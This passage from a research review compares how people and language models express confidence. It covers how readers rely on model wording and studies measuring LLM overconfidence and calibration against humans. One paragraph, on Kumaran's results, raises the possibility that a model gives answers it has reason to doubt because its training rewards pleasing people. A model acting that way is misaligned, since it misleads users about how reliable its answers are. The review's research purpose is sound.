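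MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, conclude that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how a speaker's confidence relates to accuracy. They then judge the speaker by that relationship.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that confidence is persuasive partly because speakers are penalized for being confidently wrong. A speaker who sounds sure puts their reputation at stake, which gives the listener a reason to believe them. In three experiments, participants got the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person and were more likely to follow the confident one. After the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident person more. Confident advisers also lost more trust than advisers whom people had followed because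 they seemed competent.

Overconfidence does not always damage a speaker's reputation. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that group members who had seemed confident kept their status even after the others saw how they had performed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) suspected that the results differed because of how people had expressed their confidence. The witnesses had said they were sure, while the group members had mostly shown confidence through tone and posture.

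In five experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one. At first they preferred the confident person, whether the confidence was expressed in words or in manner. After learning how well each had performed, they rated the person who had claimed confidence in words below the cautious one. They still rated the person who had only acted confident above the cautious one, unless the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference between words and manner to plausible deniability, since a loud voice doesn't show whether the speaker was 60 or 95 percent sure.

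### When accuracy is hard to check

In these experiments, the researchers told participants about the mistakes, but Sah and colleagues tested what happens when finding out takes some effort. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and better guesses earned more lottery tickets for a $100 prize. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was, and participants could revise their guesses. Confident advisers said they were 95 percent sure on average, and hesitant ones said 30 percent. Half the advisers were right about the first five photographs, and the other half were off by two to four ranges each time.

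In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They gave confident advisers who were right an average credibility rating of 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for hesitant advisers who were right. Among advisers who were always wrong, the confident ones averaged 2.23 and the hesitant ones 2.84. This agrees with the witness experiments. However, confidence made no reliable difference to how far participants moved their guesses, which depended on whether the adviser had been right. Even when the adviser was always wrong, participants moved about halfway from their first guess to the adviser's.

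In the second study, which had 377 participants, some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could give up a lottery ticket to find out. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 100 percent means they adopted it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
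| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows are reliable. Without feedback, advisers who were always wrong were as persuasive as those who were always right.

When feedback was for sale, only 44 percent of participants ever bought any. Those with a confident adviser bought it for about 13 percent of the photographs, compared with 32 percent for those with a hesitant one. Not buying was often sensible, because the price was high when nobody could win more than two tickets per photograph. People who already believe that confidence means accuracy also have less reason to check a confident adviser. But this makes overconfident advisers' mistakes the least likely to be discovered.

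People who bought feedback moved 67 percent of the way towards confident advisers and 68 percent of the way towards hesitant ones. Those who didn't buy it moved 83 percent of the way towards confident advisers and 42 percent of the way towards hesitant ones. Buying feedback may have made people rely less on confidence, or the people who bought it may have been more skeptical to begin with.

Listeners therefore seem to penalize overclaiming only when they see the error, remember how sure the speaker was, and connect the two. Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks had done, yet thought the overconfident adviser had been right more often. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had little reason to pay attention because they were not making their own predictions for money. The 15-point difference in confidence may also have been too small for them to notice.

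### Readers of model text

Readers of a model's answer can judge its confidence only from its words, not from voice or posture. According to earlier research summarized in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), hedges such as "might" and "seems" lower readers' trust, while phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt" raise it even when the answer is wrong.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

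Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared the internal confidence of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) with readers' confidence in the models' answers. They measured how well each model's internal confidence matched its accuracy and distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, then asked readers how likely each answer was to be right. Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence came closer to the model's, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

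*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) concludes from such results that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. These benefits depend largely on reliability, because if a model hedges at random, readers will trust all its answers less without learning which ones are wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment with 210 people that shows the difference. They read the record of a puzzle task in which a "helper" gave instructions without seeing the board and a "worker" placed the pieces, getting only 36 percent right. They saw the worker's latest message and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident the worker seemed and how likely the move was to be correct. The last column of the table shows how much higher they rated correct moves than wrong ones.

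| What participants saw | Worker's apparent confidence | Perceived correctness | Correct moves rated higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 86 | 78 | 0 |
| More detailed message | 86 | 67 | 17 |
| Hedged message | 59 | 56 | 28 |
| The board itself | 83 | 54 | 27 |
| "Self-hedged" message | 57 | 62 | 9 |

With a generic message, participants were fairly sure the move was correct whether it was or not. The hedged message helped them tell right moves from wrong ones as much as seeing the board did. The more detailed message also helped, although it made the worker seem no less confident. Readers can therefore use details to judge a claim even when the tone stays the same.

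In an exploratory test, the "self-hedged" message made the worker sound about as unsure as the hedged message did, but it helped participants much less. A message therefore has to express doubt where the mistakes are, not just sound unsure.

### Reliance in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combined how often models are wrong when they sound sure with how often people rely on them. They gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and prompted the models to say how sure they were. Human raters sorted GPT-4o's confidence phrases as weak, moderate or strong. Strong meant near-absolute certainty, such as "I am 100% sure". Classifiers trained on those ratings sorted the Llama models' phrases.

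The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three pairs of languages: English with French, German or Japanese. Each person got 60 hard geography questions, half in each language. For each question, they saw only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. The table shows the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, and how often people relied on strong wording.

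| Language | GPT-4o wrong | Llama 3.1 70B wrong | Llama 3.1 8B wrong | People relied on strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 36% | 38% | 66% |
| French | 16% | 43% | 63% | 55% |
| German | 15% | 66% | 77% | 62% |
| Japanese | 15% | 53% | 70% | 79% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were also wrong 18 percent of the time in Mandarin. The researchers left Mandarin out of the reliance test because the models rarely produced weak expressions in that language.

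Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The result for GPT-4o is 7 percent in English and 12 percent in Japanese, and for the smaller Llama model it is 25 percent in English and 55 percent in Japanese.

These products are rough, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. They also don't show on their own that people relied too much. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89 percent of the time, so relying on them 66 percent of the time was, if anything, cautious. The smaller Llama model's strongly worded Japanese answers were right only 30 percent of the time, so relying on 79 percent of them would be far too much. But both models can write "I am 100% sure", and a reader can't tell from that phrase how likely each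 model is to be right.

Most of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak (59 percent), as is usual among Japanese speakers. But these hedges protected readers less than one might expect, because participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than they did in English. Japanese speakers often say "I think" about things they know, so readers have good reason to discount the phrase.

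### Whether readers treat models like people

The Japanese result suggests that readers interpret a model's words much as they would a person's. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges also had a clearer effect than impersonal ones, as though readers took "I'm not sure" as a speaker's description of its own uncertainty. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on models that seemed more human. This evidence is indirect. A better test would show two groups the same sentence and tell one that a person wrote it and the other that a model did.

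Human conventions can mislead readers of model text, especially when the text contains no expression of confidence. If a friend says "The capital is Tarawa", we assume she knows, because she would probably have added "I think" if she didn't. Rathi and colleagues report that models rarely express doubt or certainty unless prompted. The absence of a hedge in a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Yet people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." even more than on strongly worded ones.

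Plain statements may also escape the penalty for overclaiming, because they give an impression of certainty without explicitly claiming it, as the confident manner did in Tenney and colleagues' experiments. A reader who finds a mistake can't point to an unjustified "definitely".

### Whether readers notice enough errors

When people see an AI system's confident errors, they react much as they do to a person's. In a 2023 betting-game experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a few confident wrong answers damaged people's trust in an AI system, and that trust recovered very slowly.

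Outside an experiment, people may discover few of these errors. Suppose someone relies on 66 of 100 strongly worded English answers from GPT-4o and checks 13 percent of those 66, the rate at which Sah and colleagues' participants bought feedback on a confident adviser. If the error rate is 11 percent, that person relies on about seven wrong answers and discovers about one of them.

The confident witness lost credibility after a single mistake, so discovering one mistake could be enough to make a reader trust a confident model less. But the students read about the witness's mistake minutes after reading how sure the witness was, while a reader may discover a model's mistake weeks later, when she no longer remembers how the answer was worded. She may also blame her own question. And if she checks mainly the answers that contain hedges, most of the mistakes she finds will be there, and she will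 conclude that the model's confident answers are more reliable than they are.

The penalty probably works better for subjects where errors are easy to discover. A user often finds out within seconds that a model's computer code doesn't run, but may never learn that its explanation of an empire's collapse was wrong, and so has little besides the wording to judge it by.

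## Tests that put people and language models on the same scale

If the wording of a model's answer doesn't make clear how far to trust it, a reader can ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. Many researchers have checked such ratings against accuracy, but a fair comparison with people requires asking people and models the same questions. Two teams did this in papers published in 2025. Others tested only models and took the human result from older experiments.

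### Estimating a score before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, run between November 2023 and March 2025, that compared American participants with the best chatbots that were free to use at the time. In the first study, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard (now called Gemini) predicted the winners of American football games and estimated how many of their predictions would be right. On average, people estimated 59 percent and got 61 percent right, ChatGPT estimated 67 percent and got 66 percent right, and Bard estimated 66 percent and got 57 percent right.

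The human averages look excellent partly because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. The average person's estimate was 15.7 percentage points from their own score, compared with 9.4 points for ChatGPT. Luck accounts for much of this error. Someone who correctly thinks she has a 60 percent chance on each of 15 games will miss her score by about 10 points on average. ChatGPT's estimates were therefore about as good as possible, although it made only nine, one per week.

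In March 2024, 106 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners of nine Academy Awards. People and ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by about 0.6 awards on average, though ChatGPT made only 15 attempts, so its overestimate could be due to chance. Gemini's average estimate equalled its average score.

In the last three studies, participants estimated their score after a short practice round and again after finishing the task, without learning which answers were right. The tasks were guessing what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed (May and June 2024), answering 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up (January and February 2025), and answering 30 questions about an unnamed university (March 2025). One trivia question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Each model did the sketch task 30 times and the other two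 100 times.

| Task | Participant | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
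| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini did worst on the sketches, recognizing fewer than one in 20, and then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. People's estimates became clearly more accurate afterwards only for the sketches. For the university questions the improvement was borderline, and for the trivia there was none, while both Claude models improved. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, therefore overstates the result when it says that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

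People lowered their average estimate after all three tasks, while the models raised theirs in eight of ten cases, all except the two for Claude Haiku. People's estimates became more accurate on the sketches and the university questions, where they had expected too much. On the trivia, their estimates had been about right, and they ended up expecting fewer correct answers than the 11 they would get by guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had underestimated its trivia score, so raising its estimate helped.

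In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer attributes the human pattern to how difficult a task feels. Someone who had no idea what several sketches showed remembers this and lowers her estimate, and he thinks chatbots lack this feeling. The trivia results also fit his explanation, since a question can feel impossible even when a guess would be right half the time. A feeling of difficulty therefore seems to make people more cautious, which improves their calibration only if they started out overconfident.

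People were no better than the models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On the trivia, people's discrimination score was 50 percent, which is what random confidence ratings would produce, compared with 57 percent for ChatGPT, 62 for Gemini and 65 for Claude Sonnet. On the sketches, people scored 79 percent, ChatGPT 76 and Gemini 74, but these differences could be due to chance. Cash and colleagues conclude that people and models judged themselves about equally accurately, with the models slightly ahead.

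### A quiz contest with buzzers

People did better than models in the other direct comparison. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) hired experienced quiz writers to produce 243 questions, each a series of clues that starts hard and gets easier. A moderator reads the clues aloud, and either team can interrupt by pressing a buzzer. The answer to one question was van Gogh's self-portraits. GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while the human team waited for more clues, answered correctly and won 10.

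Seventeen teams of experienced players and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct) played 93 matches, 55 of them between people and a model. The matches produced 1,749 records of timing, accuracy and confidence. Neither people nor models had to state their confidence as a number, because buzzing is itself a sign of confidence. The top quarter of human teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct buzzes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams.

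Some of this could reflect differences in knowledge, so Sung and colleagues also gave 15 players written questions and recorded their guess after each clue and whether they would buzz. On most questions, players who had the right answer were more than 50 percent likely to buzz, while models that had it were less than 45 percent likely. Most players knew less than the best models for most of each question, but they had better discrimination, meaning they were better at recognizing when they knew the answer. Because a buzz is a yes-or-no choice, it can't show whether the answers someone gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time.

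The contest also put the models at a disadvantage. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they wrote the clues, and were told to keep it wrong until near the end. They could also include clues that made it confidently wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues complained that quiz writers had done much the same to people by choosing misleading questions. The models also didn't decide when to buzz. The researchers set a confidence threshold for each model using older, easier questions, and a threshold that suits easy questions will produce too many wrong buzzes on hard ones if the model's confidence doesn't fall enough.

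The size of the human advantage also depends on the model and the measure. In every subject, GPT-4's ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes was worse than people's, while GPT-4o's was slightly better. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's higher overall rate of wrong buzzes, and it weakens the main conclusion that people are generally better calibrated.

Sung and colleagues also proposed a score, CalScore, that penalizes confident mistakes most when people don't yet know the answer. For each clue, g is 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, c is the model's confidence from 0 to 1, and h is the share of human buzzes so far that were correct:

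CalScore = 1 − average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

A lower CalScore is better. When the models stated their confidence in words or numbers, GPT-4 scored 0.588, GPT-4o 0.604 and Mistral 0.881. CalScore measures knowledge as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is 50 percent sure of every guess and right half the time would score about 0.5, because its right and wrong guesses cancel. A model with zero confidence in everything would also score about 0.5, which is better than any of the six models that Sung and colleagues scored. The scores therefore show that these models' confident errors outweighed their confident successes on the early clues. CalScore can't be used to compare the models' calibration with people's, because people don't get a CalScore.

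### How far confidence follows difficulty

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether models' confidence falls as questions get harder, as people's does. They gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. They compared the results with Moore and Healy's 2008 results for people, but the models answered different questions because the originals were not available. Like people, the models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

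Llama's scores show how little confidence can change when accuracy falls. When the researchers simply asked for an answer and a confidence, Llama got 90 percent of the high-school biology questions right and 31 percent of the expert chemistry questions, with expected calibration errors of 2 and 51 points. If it was overconfident throughout on the chemistry, its average confidence was about 81 percent there and roughly 90 percent on the biology, a drop of about 9 points while its accuracy fell by 59.

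Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on a wider range of questions. Across all the question sets, the models' confidence was 88 percent and their accuracy was 79 percent, but they behaved very differently from one set to another. The table shows the average results for the eleven models on each set.

| Question set | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
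| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic problems) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

If each set had equal weight, confidence would average 80 percent and accuracy 73 percent. The gap depends on the mix of questions, as it did for people in the quizzes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants in 1977 were overconfident by 8 points, about the same as these models, but the similarity means little because the questions were different. Michael and colleagues had no human participants, so they took their comparison with people from the older literature.

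The 59 percent average accuracy on the logic problems combines two different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got at least 95 percent right, with average confidence of 94 percent. The other seven models got between 29 and 45 percent right, yet their confidence averaged 78 percent. The groups' average confidence differed by only 16 percentage points, although their average accuracy differed by 59.

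### Predicting when someone will die

In most tests, questions that differ in difficulty also differ in subject and style. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. A guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years, but a guess about a 25-year-old is unlikely to be within one year.

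When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2 percent and the true probability of being right was 9.6 percent. When it could be off by up to 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent. The true probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. Someone who can't tell hard questions from easy ones will show the same pattern without any bias, as Fay did in the quiz section. But each LifeEval question includes the margin, so the models had the information they needed to adjust their confidence.

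The models differed widely in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Five were reasoning models, which companies market as working through a problem before answering: GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for these five and 0.48 for the other six. Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence increases with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence changes as much as the true probability and 1 means that it doesn't change at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05, while Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged about 80 percent, scored 0.996.

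Memorization may explain part of the reasoning models' advantage. The life tables are public, and an automated check found clear signs that the models had used values from them in about 71 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50 percent of those from GPT-o3. In the 36 GPT-o3 answers without such signs, the score for how much its overconfidence rose with difficulty was 0.41, compared with 0.19 across all its answers. But the two Claude reasoning models hardly ever used table values, and with scores of 0.18 and 0.33 they still adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than most of the other six models. Reasoning therefore seems to help, but probably less than the correlations suggest.

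Like people, models also tend to give round numbers. The reasoning models gave a multiple of 5 percent in 61 percent of their LifeEval answers, and the other models did so in 91 percent.

### Higher confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Most of the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested expected a higher score after answering than before. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, looked at a possible reason. They tested a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). They showed each model a multiple-choice question with one of the four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message.

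The models were more confident in the same answers when those answers were presented as their own. The difference averaged 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the word "true", 18 points when the models gave a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from phrases from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied greatly between models. For percentages, it was 35 points in the larger Qwen3 and less than 2 in the larger Llama.

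Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the answer in the user's message when asking for a model's confidence, which improved calibration. Their test favours this remedy because three of the four options for every question are wrong, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its score. The remedy would worsen calibration on questions where the model is underconfident, such as the school science questions in Michael and colleagues' tests.

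The effect may also have inflated one of Michael and colleagues' results. In HaluEval, about half of the answers were deliberately false and none came from the model, but the prompt labeled each one "your old answer". Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96 percent, although only 52 percent were correct. GPT-o3's average was 54 percent with the same prompt, so the label alone can't explain Claude's overconfidence.

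It is less clear whether people are also surer of their own answers than of a stranger's. Koriat and colleagues' quiz participants mostly looked for evidence in favour of an answer once they had chosen it, which should have this effect. But participants in Cash and colleagues' experiments became less confident about their total score after answering. A direct test would show people some of their earlier answers labelled as someone else's and ask how likely each one is to be right.

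### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may depend more on whether the model would commit to an answer than on whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in eight models, including Gemma 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The design comes from experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides how long to wait for a possible reward.

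Stated confidence was a weak guide to correctness in the four models that answered without reasoning first. Its discrimination scores were between 51 and 68 percent, compared with 62 to 80 percent for the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later stand by its answer. Across all the tests, its score for this was 16 points higher on average than its score for predicting whether the answer was right.

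A gap like this can arise for a trivial reason. If a model says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 60 percent, its confidence will predict that choice perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran statistically removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the answer probabilities, the best available measure of the model's evidence. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median score of 64 percent, but not correctness, at 49 percent. This is good evidence for the models that answered without reasoning, but weaker for the reasoning models, because their answer probabilities were a poor measure of their evidence.

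Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons why a model might be confidently wrong. It may fail to detect that its answer is wrong, or it may have information that the answer is doubtful but give it anyway because its training rewards pleasing people. Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 point towards the first reason. The model's internal state just after it answered predicted its later choice with a score of 94 percent. The same state predicted whether the answer was right with a score of only 66 percent, about as well as the model's outward signs of confidence did. Information about correctness could still exist elsewhere in the network.

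People also act on their confidence when it is wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's participants, for example, risked money on answers they felt certain of. This doesn't show that people's confidence predicts their commitment to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Testing that would require an experiment like Kumaran's with human participants.

### What a fair comparison requires

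A fair test would give people and models the same questions, about equally hard for both, and ask for their confidence in the same way. Cash and colleagues came closest to running such a test.

| Study | Newest models tested | People answered the same questions? | Confidence measured in the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | Yes |
| Sung and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | Yes | No, players chose when to buzz and researchers set the models' thresholds |
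| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | No, the human data are from 2008 | In part |
| Michael and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No human participants | – |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | No human participants | – |
| Kumaran | Gemma 4, Gemini 3 Flash | No human participants | – |

The way a model is asked for its confidence can affect its measured calibration more than the choice of model. Xu and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet about the same expert physics questions in several ways. When it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, its expected calibration error was 65 points. When it estimated how many it could answer, without answering them, the error was 17 points. Its accuracy was about the same both times, at 24 and 27 percent. A researcher could therefore make Claude 3 Sonnet look far worse than people or fairly similar to them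 by changing the prompt. On college biology, though, estimating without answering raised Llama's error from 1 to 17 points by making the model too cautious.

The 2025 review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* argues that the true test of a model's confidence is to ask the model directly, in words or numbers, instead of inferring its uncertainty from outside. This method suits comparisons with people, who can also state their confidence but have no token probabilities.

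People and a language model can get the same average score on a test even if different questions are hard for each. For example, one half of the questions could be hard for people and the other half hard for the model. People and ChatGPT-4 recognized about the same number of sketches, and the same ones tended to be hard for both, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 20 words. On the trivia questions, people's accuracy didn't reliably correlate with any model's.

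The comparison also depends on which people are tested. Sung and colleagues recruited experienced quiz players, but even their skill varied so much that the best teams clearly beat the models and others did not. Cash and colleagues paid ordinary people on a survey website, with small bonuses for accurate estimates. Their human averages combine over a hundred people, while each model's average comes from repeated runs of one system. After the trivia, the standard deviation of people's estimates was 3.8 questions, compared with about 1 for the models. Some people judged themselves much better than any model did, and some much worse.

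Cash and colleagues also avoided questions that a chatbot can easily look up. On the Psychonomic Society podcast, Oppenheimer says that people with a map and chatbots with internet access would both name capital cities correctly and with high confidence. Leaving out such questions makes sense for studying uncertainty, but the results then describe how models behave on hard questions, while a typical user may ask many easy ones.

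### Which results may be out of date

Every model in the two direct comparisons dates from March 2025 or earlier, and companies have released more capable ones since. Gemini 1.5 Flash's failure with the sketches is probably a poor guide to newer models, because its main problem was recognizing the images. The exact scores in the buzzer contest are probably out of date too, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o got fewer than half of the answers right until they had received at least 90 percent of the clues.

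Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* describes the research's two-year span as a strength because overconfidence appeared in successive versions of the chatbots. But the tasks changed along with the versions, so the studies can't show whether calibration was improving. ChatGPT was well calibrated on football in 2023 and overconfident by more than 6 questions out of 30 in 2025, probably because the questions were different.

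Michael and colleagues gave different versions of a model the same questions, and the newer version wasn't always better calibrated. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 60 percent confidence, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96 percent with an accuracy of 52 percent. Overconfidence persists among the newest models in these studies. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4, answering without reasoning first, gave 100 percent confidence on more than 98 percent of the questions in a hard multiple-choice set. It got fewer than half of the set right, so at most about half of the answers it gave with 100 percent confidence can have been correct. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1977 study, about 80 percent of the answers people called certain were right, though the questions were much easier.

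Average overconfidence is the finding most likely to change. If a new model answers more questions correctly but states the same confidence, its overconfidence shrinks and can turn into underconfidence, as on the school science questions. Its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones may not have improved.

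## Whether wording and reasoning length in model output track accuracy

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it for a confidence percentage. They see the answer's wording and, with a reasoning model, how long it worked before answering and sometimes part of its reasoning trace, the text it wrote along the way. Researchers can check whether these cues predict a model's errors, as psychologists did with people's hedges and pauses. Researchers can also give a model the same question twenty times, with no record of the earlier attempts.

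### Scoring wording and uncertainty

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithful expression, or how well a model's wording matches its own uncertainty. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each answer into separate claims and rated how decisively the text presented each one, from 0 to 1. These ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.67 on 300 short answers containing hedges and at 0.68 on 800 longer texts, so they capture less than half of the variation in how decisive a text sounds to people. The ratings may be good enough for averages over thousands of answers, but not for judging one sentence.

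To estimate the model's uncertainty, the researchers had it answer the same question 20 more times. Its confidence in a claim was the share of those answers that supported the claim, with half credit for answers that didn't address it. The faithfulness of an answer is then

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "The last tram ran in 1962, probably in June." It states the year without hedging, so the year has a decisiveness of 1, but only 60 percent of the repeated answers support it. The word "probably" lowers the month's decisiveness to 0.7, and 70 percent of the repeated answers support it. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2, so the answer scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

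Agreement between repeated answers shows how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers by the 8-billion-parameter version to the same question matched 65 percent of the time without reasoning and 77 percent of the time with it. Matching wrong answers also became more common with reasoning in the other nine comparisons. A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, but it is more likely to repeat the ones it makes. If it gives the same wrong answer 20 times, the word "definitely" accurately describes its consistency even though the answer is wrong.

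Researchers could instead use the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, but these can be worse. In the same Qwen3 model, a higher answer probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off and wrong answers with reasoning on.

### How faithful the wording is

Liu, Yona and their co-authors tested 16 models, including GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and several versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on ten sets of questions. They sorted answers into ten confidence bands and gave each band equal weight. Without equal weighting, a model that is usually confident could score well by always sounding certain.

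When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedges, even when the model was very unsure. A model that always sounds certain would score about 0.5, because weighting the bands spreads its confidence evenly from 0 to 1, so the average gap between how certain it sounds and how confident it is would be a half. Asking for uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best prompt for each model and question set.

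The researchers then wrote system prompts that described the model as very sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedges. On one set of factual questions, this raised GPT-4o Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to more than 0.7. People preferred the resulting answers 83 percent of the time over answers to prompts that simply asked the model to express uncertainty.

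These gains are hard to interpret. A model that sounded half sure of everything would score 0.75, because its average gap would be 0.25. One that chose its tone at random would score 0.67. A score of 0.75 could therefore come from hedging in the right places or from hedging moderately everywhere, and only the first would help a reader tell which claims to doubt. Across the question sets, the models' average decisiveness was also barely related to their average confidence. With the ordinary prompts, 14 of the 16 correlations were between −0.22 and 0.23.

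### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

If a model uses "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, a reader could learn what it means. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested for this consistency by counting how often answers containing each phrase were right. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on seven sets of questions.

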